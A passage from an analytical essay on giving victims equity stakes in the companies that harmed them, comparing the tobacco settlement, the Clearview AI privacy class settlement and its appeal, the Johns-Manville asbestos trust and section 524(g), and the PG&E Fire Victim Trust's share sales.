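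Most of the 10-cent increase came too early to show how states behaved once they depended on the settlement money. Eight cents had already appeared in 1998, and the states didn't sign the agreement until November of that year. The lawsuits may still have weakened the industry's political influence. Golden and colleagues, who followed taxes for longer, found that inflation-adjusted state cigarette taxes grew by about 1% a year before the settlement and 7% a year from 2000 to 2011. States kept raising taxes after the settlement, though they might have raised them even faster without the payments, because public opinion was turning against smoking over the same period.

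Viscusi and Hersch report that states spent only 3.5% of the money on tobacco control between 2000 and 2005. Slightly more went to tobacco growers and the economies of tobacco regions. *Tobacco Cessation Quitline Spending in 2005 and 2006* found that states that had sold some of their payments spent less per person on telephone lines that help people quit, though those states may have been shorter of money. Low spending shows that legislatures had other priorities, but it doesn't show that they wanted people to smoke.

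The way the agreement divides the money may explain why states protected the companies but still raised taxes. Each state receives a fixed percentage of a total that depends on national sales. Suppose a state with a 2% share persuades its residents to smoke a million fewer packs. At 33 cents a pack, the companies pay about $330,000 less, but the state loses only about $6,600. If Philip Morris had missed its payment in 2003, the same state would have lost about $52 million. The state therefore had a strong reason to keep the company solvent, even though it had almost no reason to keep its own residents smoking. No state depended heavily on the money either, which came to about 1% of state revenue or less in 2003.

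States also contain people with different jobs and interests. Derthick points out that states did not act as "whole governments" even when they sued, because attorneys general could sue without the rest of the state agreeing. In 2003 New York passed one of the country's toughest laws against smoking in public places while it was preparing to sell its tobacco bonds, according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Reclaim Democracy. A victims' trust has no health department or voters, and if its only duty is to collect money for people already injured, nobody within it has the job of reducing the harm.

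## The Clearview AI settlement: a stake without votes

The people who sued Clearview would have had even less say over the company than the states had over the cigarette makers. The states obtained limits on advertising and could raise taxes, while the Clearview class agreed to take only a share of the company's value. The case is therefore close to a test of what such a share does by itself.

### Billions of faces and an Illinois law

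Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Its software copies photographs and turns each face in them into a facial vector, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), Sharon Johnson Coleman, the federal trial judge in Illinois who handled the case, writes that the database had grown to three billion images by early 2020, when the New York Times exposed the company. The first class action reached her court within days, and ten more cases eventually joined it.

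Illinois was a good place to sue because of its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which forbids private companies to profit from measurements of people's faces, or to collect them without written consent. A person can claim at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, though the Illinois Supreme Court has not settled whether judges must award these sums. At $1,000 each, claims by 225,000 of the state's more than 12 million residents would have come to $225 million, which is all that Clearview was later thought to be worth.

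Nobody else in the class had such a strong claim. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied mainly on broader laws about privacy and the use of people's pictures, which had never produced a judgment in a facial recognition case. People in the rest of the country had little more than a claim for unjust enrichment, an argument that Clearview should hand over what it had earned from their faces.

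### Why the lawyers took a percentage

In mid-2022 the two sides hired Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge, to mediate. The class wanted a large cash payment, Clearview said it could not afford one, and the talks failed. They resumed in February 2023 on the understanding that any deal would have to include a stake in the company. Andersen had studied Clearview's finances and doubted that it had enough money to last through a trial.

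Agreeing on the percentage took more than six months. Andersen said that too small a stake would not have paid the class enough, while a larger one might have put off the new investors Clearview needed to survive. The need to attract investors therefore helped to limit the award, although it was unrelated to how much harm Clearview did.

All eight people who then represented the class refused the deal. Loevy & Loevy, the law firm leading the case, blamed its disagreements over strategy with the lawyers who by then represented them. Some of these lawyers wanted to settle for restrictions on Clearview alone, others wanted to keep suing until it went bankrupt, and others wanted to pursue the companies that had used its database. The firm found four new representatives, who accepted the deal.

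### What the class would have received

Under the agreement, which the parties filed in June 2024, the class would never actually own shares. It would have a right to money equal to the value of a 23% stake, measured by the shares that existed on 6 September 2023. It could collect in any of four ways:

- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
- Clearview merges with another company, or sells itself or nearly all its assets.
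- The settlement master sells the class's right to an outside buyer.
- The settlement master gives up the stake and demands 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval. The deadline for this demand was 30 September 2027.

The settlement master, Sidney Schenkier, could inspect Clearview's books, interview its managers twice a year and find out the price of any private share sales. These rights would help him decide when to collect, but they gave him no power over how Clearview used its database.

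The class's 23% could also shrink. Clearview promised to treat the stake no worse than its founders' shares, but Schaack points out that investors in startups often demand preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' shares do. Suppose new investors pay $50 million for preferred shares amounting to 20% of the company, and Clearview later sells for $100 million. The new investors can take back their $50 million first, which leaves the class with 23% of the remaining $50 million, or $11.5 million. If all the shares ranked equally, the class would have 18.4% of the company and receive $18.4 million. The founders lose in the same proportion, so Clearview would have kept its promise.

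In January 2024 the parties valued Clearview at about $225 million, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The lawyers would take 39.1% of that, about $20.2 million, leaving about $31.5 million for the class. The firm handling the claims expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims, so the average payment would be about $250 to $485. But each Illinois claimant would get ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. The table shows how this might work with 100,000 claims, using invented numbers of claims for each group.

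| Where claimants lived | Claims | Shares each | Payment each | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 20,000 | 10 | $788 | $15.8 million |
| California, New York or Virginia | 30,000 | 5 | $394 | $11.8 million |
| Anywhere else in the US | 50,000 | 1 | $79 | $3.9 million |

Even the Illinois claimants would get less than the $1,000 their state's law provides. The class included almost everyone in the country whose face had appeared online, but very few filed a claim, so most would get nothing.

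For Clearview's owners, though, 23% was a lot to give up. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the same Illinois law, but the district court noted that this was less than 1% of Facebook's value. The TikTok and Snap settlements were also each less than 1% of the company's value.

The 17% option was supposed to guarantee the class a payment if Clearview neither sold itself nor went public. For that payment to match the $51.75 million estimate, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue in the two and a half years between approval and the deadline, or roughly $120 million a year. Coleman approved the deal without seeing the company's revenue statements.

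### The objections and the replies

Coleman received sixteen objections, and 1,008 people asked to leave the class. She called this remarkably little opposition for such a large group. But these numbers are weak evidence of what most members thought. Clearview did not know the names of the people in its database, so nobody could write to them, and the claims firm relied largely on online advertisements.

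Public Citizen's clients, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that class members might receive nothing while losing the right to bring privacy claims that their lawyers had never raised in the case. The deal also protected Macy's, a department store chain that had used Clearview, without requiring it to pay. Coleman answered that settlements often cover related claims, and that Macy's had never held the face data itself.

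Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal, saying it had "severe flaws", according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). They suggested that Clearview might not be as poor as it claimed, and argued that a 23% stake would not "redirect the company's moral compass". But they did not want to stop the police from using the database. When the case reached the appeals court, the states asked for an order to stop Clearview using class members' faces, or at least to make it let anyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

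Jon Loevy, the lead lawyer for the class, told reporters that Clearview "did not have anywhere near the cash to pay fair compensation", according to Fortune (2024). In a court filing that the National Law Review quoted, he described the company and the class as "trapped together on a sinking ship". Andersen agreed that even a victory at trial might bring the class very little.

This is a good answer to people who wanted more money, but it does not address the objection of those who wanted Clearview to stop, some of whom would have accepted its bankruptcy. The financial records were confidential, so the objectors had to rely on Andersen's account of them. In August 2024 Ton-That told a magazine that Clearview could earn $1 billion or $2 billion a year within five or ten years, though that would not have helped it pay a judgment in 2024.

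### The appeal and what followed

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, heard the case in January 2026. The judges voiced doubts about the settlement but pressed the objectors' lawyer to suggest a fair alternative, according to *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* (Bott, 2026).

In the decision of 13 July 2026, Hamilton first considered whether the deal needed an injunction. Illinois law could not support a nationwide order, because only Illinois residents had sued under it. The usual remedy for unjust enrichment is money, and the objectors found no biometric privacy class action in which such a claim had led to an injunction. To get one here, the class would almost certainly have had to go to trial. It might have lost, and a trial might have used up Clearview's assets anyway.

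Hamilton also accepted the stake. Nobody disputed that the two sides had bargained hard over the 23%, and the lawyers would collect their fee only when the class was paid. Hamilton acknowledged that the objection to tying victims' compensation to the company's growth might matter in other cases, but gave it little weight here because the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. A court might therefore be less willing to approve a stake in a company whose continuing business is plainly illegal.

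The court rejected the settlement because of how it divided the money. Every representative who approved the 10–5–1 split lived in one of the four favoured states. They belonged to the nationwide class too, but a smaller share for people elsewhere meant more money for them. Hamilton thought the ranking of the groups might well be right, since Illinois residents had the strongest claims. But because no one had bargained only for the people who would get one share, the court couldn't tell whether the fair ratio was ten to one or, say, three to one.

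Hamilton also said that if the parties reach another settlement, Coleman should consider why all eight original representatives had been replaced, which he called a potential "red flag". If the new deal resembles the old one, she must find out how much the 17% option is worth, because Schenkier should probably use it if no sale or flotation happens before the deadline.

The ruling sent the two sides back to negotiations, according to Biometric Update, but they do not appear to have announced a new agreement. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case ends with the July decision. The parties are free to negotiate a quite different settlement. If Clearview has more money than in 2023, the class has less reason to accept a stake instead of cash.

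### What changed Clearview's conduct

Most of the restrictions on Clearview come from the lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five Illinois groups brought in May 2020. They asked for limits on the company's conduct, not damages. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* of 2022, Clearview accepted the permanent nationwide ban on private access and agreed to stay out of the Illinois market for five years, including sales to the state's police. Illinois residents can submit a photograph and ask Clearview to block results that show them. For five years, Clearview must also try to filter out photographs taken or uploaded in Illinois.

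These limits have large gaps. Clearview can still sell to federal agencies and to police in every other state, and the five-year terms run out in about May 2027. It had to delete its old facial vectors, but the agreement allowed it to create them again. It had stopped selling to private customers before it signed, so the ban mainly kept it from starting again. But the ban permanently closed a market that had included large retailers, and the ACLU can go back to court if Clearview breaks it.

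The equity deal imposed no limits on Clearview, which kept growing while the deal took shape. Its database held about 10 billion images in October 2021, 40 billion in November 2023 and 50 billion in June 2024. It grew by a little over a billion images a month both before and after September 2023, the date that fixed the class's percentage. Schaack reports that police searches doubled to two million in the year to June 2024. These figures predate Coleman's approval of the deal, so they can't show what a completed settlement would have done. But the prospect of giving up 23% of the company evidently didn't stop its owners from expanding the business that had led to the lawsuits. In July 2026, Cushing and Masnick's blog Techdirt still listed Clearview among the surveillance companies that US immigration authorities were paying.

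There was little reason to expect anything else, since giving up a share of profit doesn't change which course is most profitable. The 17% option differed a little because it took a cut of revenue, much as the tobacco payments took a cut of every pack. But one more search probably costs Clearview very little, so it would still profit from selling one after giving up 17% of the price.

The comparison with the ACLU isn't entirely fair to the class's lawyers. The ACLU settled first and obtained the restrictions that Illinois law supported best. Loevy & Loevy argued that another injunction under the same law would add nothing. The ACLU also had no compensation to lose by insisting on restrictions, while the class was bargaining with a company that could pay little cash and was unlikely to give up its main business.

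State laws on personal data have also changed Clearview's behaviour. By March 2025, they had led it to let residents of twelve states opt out of its database. Clearview's lawyers see the survival of its police business as a benefit of the equity deal. According to Biometric Update, they said the service had made the FBI three times more effective at searching for victims of online child sexual abuse.

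The settlement could still have deterred other companies. Clearview's owners agreed to give up nearly a quarter of the startup's value, a much larger proportion than Facebook's owners lost. But other founders could also see that Clearview kept its database, its customers and its independence, and that six years after the first lawsuit its owners had yet to pay the class anything. It is unknown whether anyone took more care as a result.

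### How to design a better stake

Schaack thinks Coleman should have sent the parties back to improve the deal, and proposes four safeguards for future cases. The first is the presumption against approval. To overcome it, the parties would have to show that more litigation would soon bankrupt the company, that the stake is likely to be worth more than a claim in bankruptcy, and that no other kind of settlement would work. Without this safeguard, a healthy company could use a stake as a cheap loan, investing money it would normally have to pay the class at once.

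Her second safeguard would have judges check the company's value more closely. They would see its private accounts and consult venture capital experts, who might discount forecasts made during a boom. Schaack assumes Clearview could have satisfied both tests, but thinks it failed the other two.

The third would protect the stake after approval. A settlement could keep the class's stake at 23% by requiring the company to give the class new shares whenever it issued them to others, or it could limit how many shares the company issued. She would also want the settlement master to understand startup investing, or to work with a team that did. But if the class's percentage can never fall, the other owners must give up more each time the company raises money, and new investors may be harder to find.

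Two earlier settlements protected the value of a stake in other ways. In one of them, in 1989, investors who had sued TSO Financial accepted $2.1 million of its shares and $750,000 in cash. The company promised that if its shares did not trade at $12 or more for ten days in a row within four years, it would pay the difference. Clearview's shares had no market price to compare with such a target. A promise like this also falls due when the company is doing badly, so it would have been worth little from Clearview, which might not have survived a trial.

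The T-Cubed settlement put assets into the landowners' new company at the start, so their shares had some value even if the business later failed. This worked because T-Cubed could separate those assets from the rest of its business. Clearview has essentially one asset, a database tied to the software that searches it, so a class-owned company would have had to take over almost everything. Schaack thinks Clearview would have chosen bankruptcy rather than agree to that.

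The fourth safeguard deals with the awkwardness of making victims depend on the company's success. It includes the market among class members, which Hamilton called "intriguing". Schaack would exclude outsiders at first, because an investor who bought a large block might pressure the settlement master, and investors might encourage lawsuits to get into promising startups. Trading among class members would still be difficult, because many portions might be worth less than $100 and buyers would have to guess at the value of a company whose accounts they could not see. The market would let people cash out sooner, but it would not change how Clearview behaved.

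Schaack would therefore also require judges to reject any future stakes settlement that did not limit the company's conduct. Clearview would probably refuse to stop selling to the police, but it might accept the nationwide opt-out that the states requested, since it already offers an opt-out in twelve states. Weissman and Claypool argued that people outside the four favoured states were likely to care more about such limits because they had the least money to gain. In the example above, they would lose only $79 each even if they gave up their whole payment. The appeals court has now required that these people have their own representative in any new settlement, who could bargain for an opt-out even if the others would prefer a larger payment.

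## Asbestos trusts: victims as majority owners

The Clearview class would have had no say over the company. By contrast, a trust acting for people injured by Johns-Manville's asbestos came to hold about 80% of the company's shares, and from late 1992 it could vote them. Johns-Manville is therefore a good case for examining whether control by victims makes a company safer.

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral whose fibres scar the lungs and cause cancers, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The cancers usually appear 15 to 40 years after exposure. Johns-Manville was America's leading asbestos producer. By 1982 it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits and over 400 new ones a month, according to *Resolving Asbestos Claims* (1990) by Smith, the trust's executive director. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in August 1982.

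The plan that ended the bankruptcy took effect on 28 November 1988. The company, renamed Manville, kept its remaining businesses, and the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust took over its liability for asbestos injuries. An injunction barred injured people from suing Manville itself. The bankruptcy court noted in *Matter of Johns-Manville Corp* (1986) that the plan would give the victims the beneficial interest in a working company. But the court's priority was to keep Manville in business so that it could go on paying "until the last asbestos victim is found and paid".

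### What the trust received

Two of the judges who later supervised the trust, Jack Weinstein and Burton Lifland, described its funding in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995). The table combines their figures with Smith's.

| Asset | Amount | When it would bring in money |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance money, cash and sums owed to Manville | $869 million | From 1988 |
| Two bonds | $1.8 billion | $75 million a year from 1991 to 2014 |
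| Common stock | 24 million shares | When Manville paid dividends or the trust sold |
| Convertible preferred stock | 7.2 million shares | After conversion into 72 million common shares |
| Share of profits | Up to 20% a year | From 1992, for as long as the trust needed it |

The trust's 24 million common shares were half of the total. Converting its preferred stock would add 72 million, giving it 96 million of 120 million shares, or 80%. The bonds also made the trust Manville's largest creditor. Smith wrote that the trust "in effect, owns Manville", but it could not yet use much of what it owned to pay medical bills, and the plan restricted sales of its assets.

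### From shares to votes

The trust had to wait four years for control. Its voting rights began on 28 November 1992, as Manville's general counsel told former employees in *Dick Von Wald Speaks to Retirees* (1993), a Manville Retirees Association newsletter. In December it converted its preferred stock, which raised its stake to 80%. By the following April, three of its trustees sat on Manville's board. The trust planned to vote all its shares at the June shareholders' meeting for a list of directors that the company had already accepted.

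Contracts with Manville prevented the trust from making some decisions. When the two planned for the sale of a large subsidiary in 1995, they agreed that directors independent of the trust would decide how much of the proceeds to spend repaying certain debts and buying back preferred stock. Shareholders would receive only the remainder. Otherwise, a majority owner in urgent need of cash might have taken so much that the company could not pay its lenders. Manville's *Profit Sharing Exchange Agreement* (1995) also made the payout conditional on Manville remaining solvent.

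The same agreement required Manville to get the trust's written consent before accepting any payment for the sale other than cash in full at closing.

### Why the trust needed cash

The planners had expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the life of the trust, at an average of $25,000 each. By the end of March 1990, the trust had received more than 140,000, and the claims it settled in 1989 averaged over $40,000. In its first year, it also paid more than $600 million to people who had sued before the bankruptcy.

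Legal costs made the shortage worse. Claimants could sue the trust if it did not process their claims within 120 days, and it often could not. Other asbestos companies also brought the trust into their cases. By the spring of 1990 it was a party to more than 90,000 lawsuits and, as Weinstein wrote in *Findley v. Blinken* (1990), effectively out of money. The first bond payment was more than a year away. That summer the courts stopped the trust from paying anyone except people in desperate health or severe financial hardship.

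The original plan promised to pay every claim in full, which would have favored those first in line. The trust later projected that full payment would use up its money in 2000, after paying about 72,000 people and leaving 432,000 with nothing. It could pay all 504,000 if each person received a tenth of their claim's value, rising later to 13.6%.

The first attempt to make this change failed in December 1992. An appeals court found that groups with conflicting interests lacked separate representatives, the same kind of defect that later defeated the Clearview settlement. The courts approved a new version in January 1995.

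Owning Manville could not have given the trust enough money to pay its claims in full. The courts thought Manville's shares might sell for about $12 each under the new settlement, which would make the trust's 96 million shares worth $1.15 billion, against roughly $21 billion in claims. Even if the trustees had doubled the company's value, most claimants would still have received a small fraction of what they were owed.

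### Dividends and a company arranged for sale

The trust first used its position to get cash from Manville. In September 1990 the two agreed in principle that Manville would give the trust about $520 million more over seven years. Manville planned to do this by paying dividends of up to $650 million to all its shareholders, with 80% going to the trust. The other shareholders would get $130 million, so Manville would have to pay out $1.25 for every dollar that reached victims.

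This arrangement depended on the class settlement that the appeals court overturned in 1992. But Manville had been saving for the dividends, and its board decided to pay one anyway. In December the company paid $1.04 a share, which gave the trust about $100 million.

Von Wald told the retirees that the trust would eventually turn its shares into cash, as the original plan intended. Manville had therefore reorganised itself into a small holding company with two main subsidiaries, Riverwood, which made paper packaging, and Schuller, which made insulation. If nobody wanted to buy all of Manville, the trust might be able to sell the two businesses separately. Ownership by victims changed the company in a way that made it easier to sell.

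In 1993 the trust could wait for a good price before selling, because it would soon have more than $500 million that the courts would not yet let it pay out.

In October 1995 Manville and the trust agreed on a swap that would take effect if Manville sold Riverwood. The trust would give up its right to 20% of Manville's profits in return for new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total. Manville would distribute the sale proceeds left after permitted debt repayments and stock purchases to all shareholders as a dividend. The swap evidently went ahead, because a later contract, the *Amended and Restated Tax Matters and Amended Trust Relationship Agreement* (2000), gives 5 April 1996 as the date of the revised terms that were due when the swap closed.

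The swap was attractive to a seller because a buyer would pay less for a company that had to hand over a fifth of its profits indefinitely, and because the trust could sell ordinary shares far more easily than a right to those profits. But the trust gave up the part of its original funding that would have lasted as long as people kept falling ill, in exchange for shares that would stop bringing in money once it sold them.

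### The sale to Berkshire Hathaway

In June 2000 an investor group led by the firms Hicks Muse and Bear Stearns agreed to buy the company, by then called Johns Manville again, for $2.4 billion. The trust owned 76% of it and would have kept a smaller stake, according to CNNfn's *Johns Manville OKs buyout* (2000).

In the *Trust Voting Agreement* (2000), the trust promised the buyers that it would vote its 112.7 million shares for the deal and against any rival offer, once the bankruptcy court had approved. Until then, it could support a better bid instead, defined as one the trustees judged more favourable "from a financial point of view", considering factors such as price, financing and timing. The named factors did not include how a new owner would treat workers or customers.

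The buyout collapsed that autumn, leaving the trust without a source of "much needed cash", as Leasher (2001) told Johns Manville's retirees in *Jerry Henry Smiles*. Within weeks, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway offered $13 a share in cash for all the stock. Floor Trends' *Buffet to buy building product maker Johns Manville* valued the deal at about $1.92 billion. The trust's portion would have been about $1.47 billion if it still held the same number of shares. Berkshire completed the purchase on 27 February 2001, according to Johns Manville's *20 Year Berkshire Hathaway Anniversary*. By then, the trust had owned shares for just over 12 years and been able to vote them for about eight.

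Buffett told the chief executive to run each business as if it were his family's only asset and he planned to keep it for 50 years. The trust had reasons to sell sooner, although it expected to be paying claims until 2049 and might have made a natural long-term owner. People who were already ill needed money, and the trustees were taking a large risk by keeping so much of the fund in one building-products company. They also had a strict legal duty to preserve the trust's assets and could be personally liable for breaching it. A trust with these obligations will usually sell when it gets a good offer, as other victims' funds have done with shares in companies unrelated to asbestos.

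### What claimants received

| Period | Share of each claim's value that the trust paid |
|---|---|
| 1988 to mid-1990 | 100%, although from early 1990 it deferred part of the payment |
| Mid-1990 to early 1995 | Nothing, except in urgent cases |
| 1995 to mid-2001 | 10% |
| From June 2001 | 5% |

The cut to 5% came four months after the sale to Berkshire. The sale had raised a large amount of money for the trust, but claims were arriving much faster than the trust had expected. It received 91,000 in 2001, and forecasts of the lifetime total now ranged from 1.25 million to more than 3 million, according to Weinstein and Lifland (2002), in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*. A lawyer for the beneficiaries told the judges that the earlier projections "have always been too low".

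Many of the new claims came from people who were not seriously ill. Lawyers could find them cheaply through advertising and mass X-ray screening, and file their claims electronically against dozens of companies. From 2000, claims for conditions other than cancer accounted for 76% of the trust's payments, up from about 56% before. In 2002 the trust and the claimants' representatives responded by changing the medical requirements and the amounts assigned to each disease.

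The trust was still paying 5% of each claim's value in November 2005, when Lederer (2005) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the trust was reviewing the figure. At that rate, someone with a claim worth $200,000 received $10,000. Many victims could also collect from other companies, since a typical claimant by then named 60 to 70 of them. By September 2009 the trust had received 817,264 claims and paid out $3.9 billion, according to RAND's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010).

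These payments may still have been better than the alternatives. The trust got a majority of a working company and sold it for more than a billion dollars, which it could not have done if Manville had closed in 1982. The stake seems to have been a reasonable way to pay people the company could not afford to pay in cash.

### Whether control made Manville safer

Manville stopped making asbestos products before the trust existed, though accounts differ on when. Smith wrote in 1990 that the company had made none since 1974, except specialist products for the Defense Department and NASA. The trust's general counsel said in 2001 that Manville had continued making them until 1983, contrary to what the company said during its bankruptcy. The later date seems more likely, because *Findley v. Blinken* describes Manville as the country's leading asbestos producer in August 1982. Either way, the trustees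 began work only in 1987 and could not vote the trust's shares until late 1992.

Weinstein and Lifland credit increasingly strict federal regulation with phasing out the direct workplace exposure that caused most of the cancers. Lawsuits presumably helped as well.

The trust could still have used its control to make Manville's other products or factories safer, but the main uses of its power on record are dividends, a corporate reorganisation, a share swap and a sale. SHRM's *Company Profile* reports that Johns Manville introduced building insulation made without formaldehyde, a chemical that can cause cancer, in 2002. Berkshire had bought the company a year earlier. Work on the product may have begun while the trust was in charge, but nothing connects it to the trustees.

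The trustees had little reason to worry about safety. Their job was to increase the trust's assets and use them to compensate people injured by asbestos. Those people bore none of the harm that Manville's current business might do (b = 0 in the earlier model). This was true even of people who had yet to fall ill, because their exposure was already over.

The trustees did sue another dangerous industry when a lawsuit might bring in money. They alleged that cigarette companies had conspired to mislead workers about the combined danger of smoking and asbestos. After a two-month trial the jury could not agree, and Weinstein declared a mistrial, the retirees' newsletter reported in February 2001.

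Manville is therefore a weak test of whether victims who own a company will make it safer, but it does show that control alone isn't enough. For eight years, people acting for victims had the votes to choose the board, and they appear to have behaved much like any other owner who needed cash.

The case also provides little evidence about deterrence. Manville's owners lost heavily, and its common shareholders were the only group to vote against the plan. But the main dangers of asbestos were known by the 1930s, and many of the managers and shareholders who profited from ignoring them had left long before 1988. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 million loss 40 years away is worth only about $14 million today. A penalty in shares would do little to discourage harm that takes so long to appear, unless regulators could impose it when they discovered the exposure rather than after disease appeared.

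Later asbestos companies could not learn much from Manville's example, because most industrial use of asbestos in the United States had ended by the early 1970s, well before anyone gave victims a majority of an asbestos company's shares.

### Section 524(g)

The injunction protected Manville from lawsuits only as long as courts upheld it, which worried potential investors. In 1992 the company asked Congress to make the protection permanent. Von Wald said the bill passed the Senate 97 to 0 but stalled in the House on the last day of the session.

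Congress passed a general version in 1994 as section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. It lets a court direct all present and future asbestos claims against a company to a trust, so that nobody can sue the company over them. In return, the plan has to meet several conditions:

- The company must fund the trust at least partly with its own shares or other securities, and must also owe it future payments.
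- The trust must own a majority of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary, or have a right to acquire them in specified circumstances.
- At least 75% of the current claimants who vote must approve.
- The court must appoint someone to represent people who will fall ill later, and the trust must treat their claims in substantially the same way as current ones.

The rule about shares was modelled on the Manville trust. It was meant to give future victims an "evergreen" source of money, one that keeps producing income as new people fall ill. RAND quotes a 1994 explanation that the shares align future claimants' interest in being paid with the company's interest in surviving.

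Majority ownership also gives victims a share of the injunction's value. A company becomes much more valuable once nobody can sue it over asbestos, and without the rule most of that gain might go to other owners. The 1995 opinion gives some idea of the amount. The judges thought Manville's shares might be worth about $12 with the new settlement and $10 without it, partly because the 1994 law had removed any doubt about the company's protection. Across 96 million shares, that difference came to $192 million.

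The statute, as quoted in the chapter *Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts*, lets the trust either own a majority from the beginning or be entitled to one "if specified contingencies occur". For example, a plan could leave the existing owners in charge as long as they paid and give the trust control if they defaulted, much as a lender can repossess a house.

The statute sets no conditions on the company's future conduct. Congress wanted the company to survive and keep paying victims, and by 1994 few asbestos companies were still making the products that had injured people. If a legislature copied the rule for a product still on sale, it would create a system designed to protect the seller's income.

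### Later trusts and smaller stakes

By 2011 companies had set up 60 asbestos trusts with about $37 billion in assets, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some of the companies' plans gave victims much less influence than Manville's did.

Combustion Engineering was a subsidiary of ABB, a European engineering group. Its bankruptcy plan gave the trust 80% of Combustion's shares but none of ABB's. Objectors said the trust should also have received ABB stock, but the bankruptcy court disagreed, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Combustion Engineering Can a Pre-packaged Bankruptcy Plan Satisfy 524(g)* explains. An appeals court overturned approval of the plan in 2004. Under such a plan, victims can own most of a subsidiary but have no say over the group that controlled it when the harm occurred.

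Plant Insulation, a small Californian company, sold asbestos insulation until 1971. In 2001 its president moved its remaining business to a new firm, Bayside, and Plant stopped operating. A section 524(g) plan needed a functioning company. In 2007 a committee of asbestos claimants therefore told Bayside to merge with Plant or face many lawsuits, and Bayside eventually agreed.

Plant's trust would have to buy its stake, paying $2 million for 40% of Bayside, although the bankruptcy court thought those shares were worth only $500,000. It would also receive the right to buy another 11%, for a total of 51%. After five years it could make Bayside buy the shares back, and Bayside could also buy the trust out for what it had paid plus 10% simple interest.

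| | Manville | Plant Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' stake | Half of the common stock at first, then 80% | 40%, with a right to buy another 11% |
| How the trust got it | From the company, under the plan | By paying four times the shares' estimated value |
| Votes | A majority from December 1992 | A minority unless it bought more shares |
| Way out | Sold after 12 years | Could require a buyback after five years |

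A federal appeals court rejected the Plant plan in 2013. In *In re Plant Insulation Co.*, Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain held that the trust's right to buy another 11% was not enough, because the plan did not entitle the trust to a majority of the votes either at the start or at any later time when control would meaningfully benefit it.

Insurers that had refused to settle, and could still have to pay claims under the plan, challenged it. The victims' side had not asked for more control, and the creditors' committee and the representative of future claimants both defended the plan in court.

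## Selling the stake: fire victims and retired car workers

Victims' trusts usually want to sell their shares soon after receiving them, because claimants need cash and trustees must diversify. But investors pay less for shares when they know that a large holding, such as a quarter of the company, will soon come onto the market, so a trustee who wants a good price has to sell gradually. The trust may therefore own shares for years even though it plans to sell them all, and each sale passes votes to buyers who have no connection with the victims.

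Manville's trust took twelve years to sell. A trust for Californian fire victims took three and a half.

### Half in cash, half in shares

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies energy to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Its equipment started several of the state's worst wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in January 2019. It agreed to pay roughly 70,000 victims $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in its own shares, according to ABI's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*.

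The plan took effect on 1 July 2020. The PG&E Fire Victim Trust received 476,995,175 shares, or 24.6% of the company, according to its *Schedule 13D* (2020), a form that large shareholders must file. The trust would have to sell them for just over $14 each to raise the promised $6.75 billion, as ABC30's *PG&E's trust to pay wildfire victims is millions short* explained. But the settlement had valued the shares with a formula based on PG&E's expected profits, not their market price, and they were worth $4.31 billion on the day the trust received them (Fire Victim Trust, 2023).

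The table combines the trust's later accounts and sale announcements with the 2020 accounts of the Fire Victim Trust (2021).

| | Shares | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value promised in the settlement | 477 million | $6.75 billion | $14.15 |
| Market value, 1 July 2020 | 477 million | $4.31 billion | $9.03 |
| Market value, end of 2020 | 478 million | $5.95 billion | $12.46 |
| Market value, end of 2021 | 478 million | $5.80 billion | $12.14 |
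| Five sales in 2022 | 230 million | $3.11 billion | $13.52 |
| Four sales in 2023 | 248 million | About $4.14 billion | About $16.70 |

The trust made its first sale on 31 January 2022, selling 40 million shares for a little over $12 each. ABC30 put the victims' loss on that sale, compared with the promised value, at more than $80 million. The trust sold the rest in blocks of 35 million to 68 million shares as the price rose. In July 2023, Morgan Stanley paid $17.56 a share for 60 million, according to the PG&E Fire Victim Trust (2023). The trust sold its last shares that December.

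Altogether the shares brought in about $7.24 billion, nearly half a billion dollars more than the settlement had promised, but the money arrived two and a half years late on average. The trust risked the victims' compensation by waiting to sell, and the share price happened to rise. If it had sold everything at the July 2020 price, it would have raised about $2.9 billion less, and the victims would have ended up with about 56% of what they were owed instead of 71%.

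### Why the victims still came up short

The Fire Victim Trust (2026) reported that by 30 September 2026 it had approved claims worth $19.57 billion and paid $13.72 billion. It scheduled a final payment for 14 October, which would bring the total paid to 71.25% of each approved claim.

Tying compensation to PG&E's share price "proved problematic for victims", according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2700* (2026), an analysis of a bill to help them. But the final shortfall arose because the settlement was too small, not because of the share price. Even if the shares had fetched $6.75 billion on the first day, the $13.5 billion settlement would have covered only about 69% of the claims.

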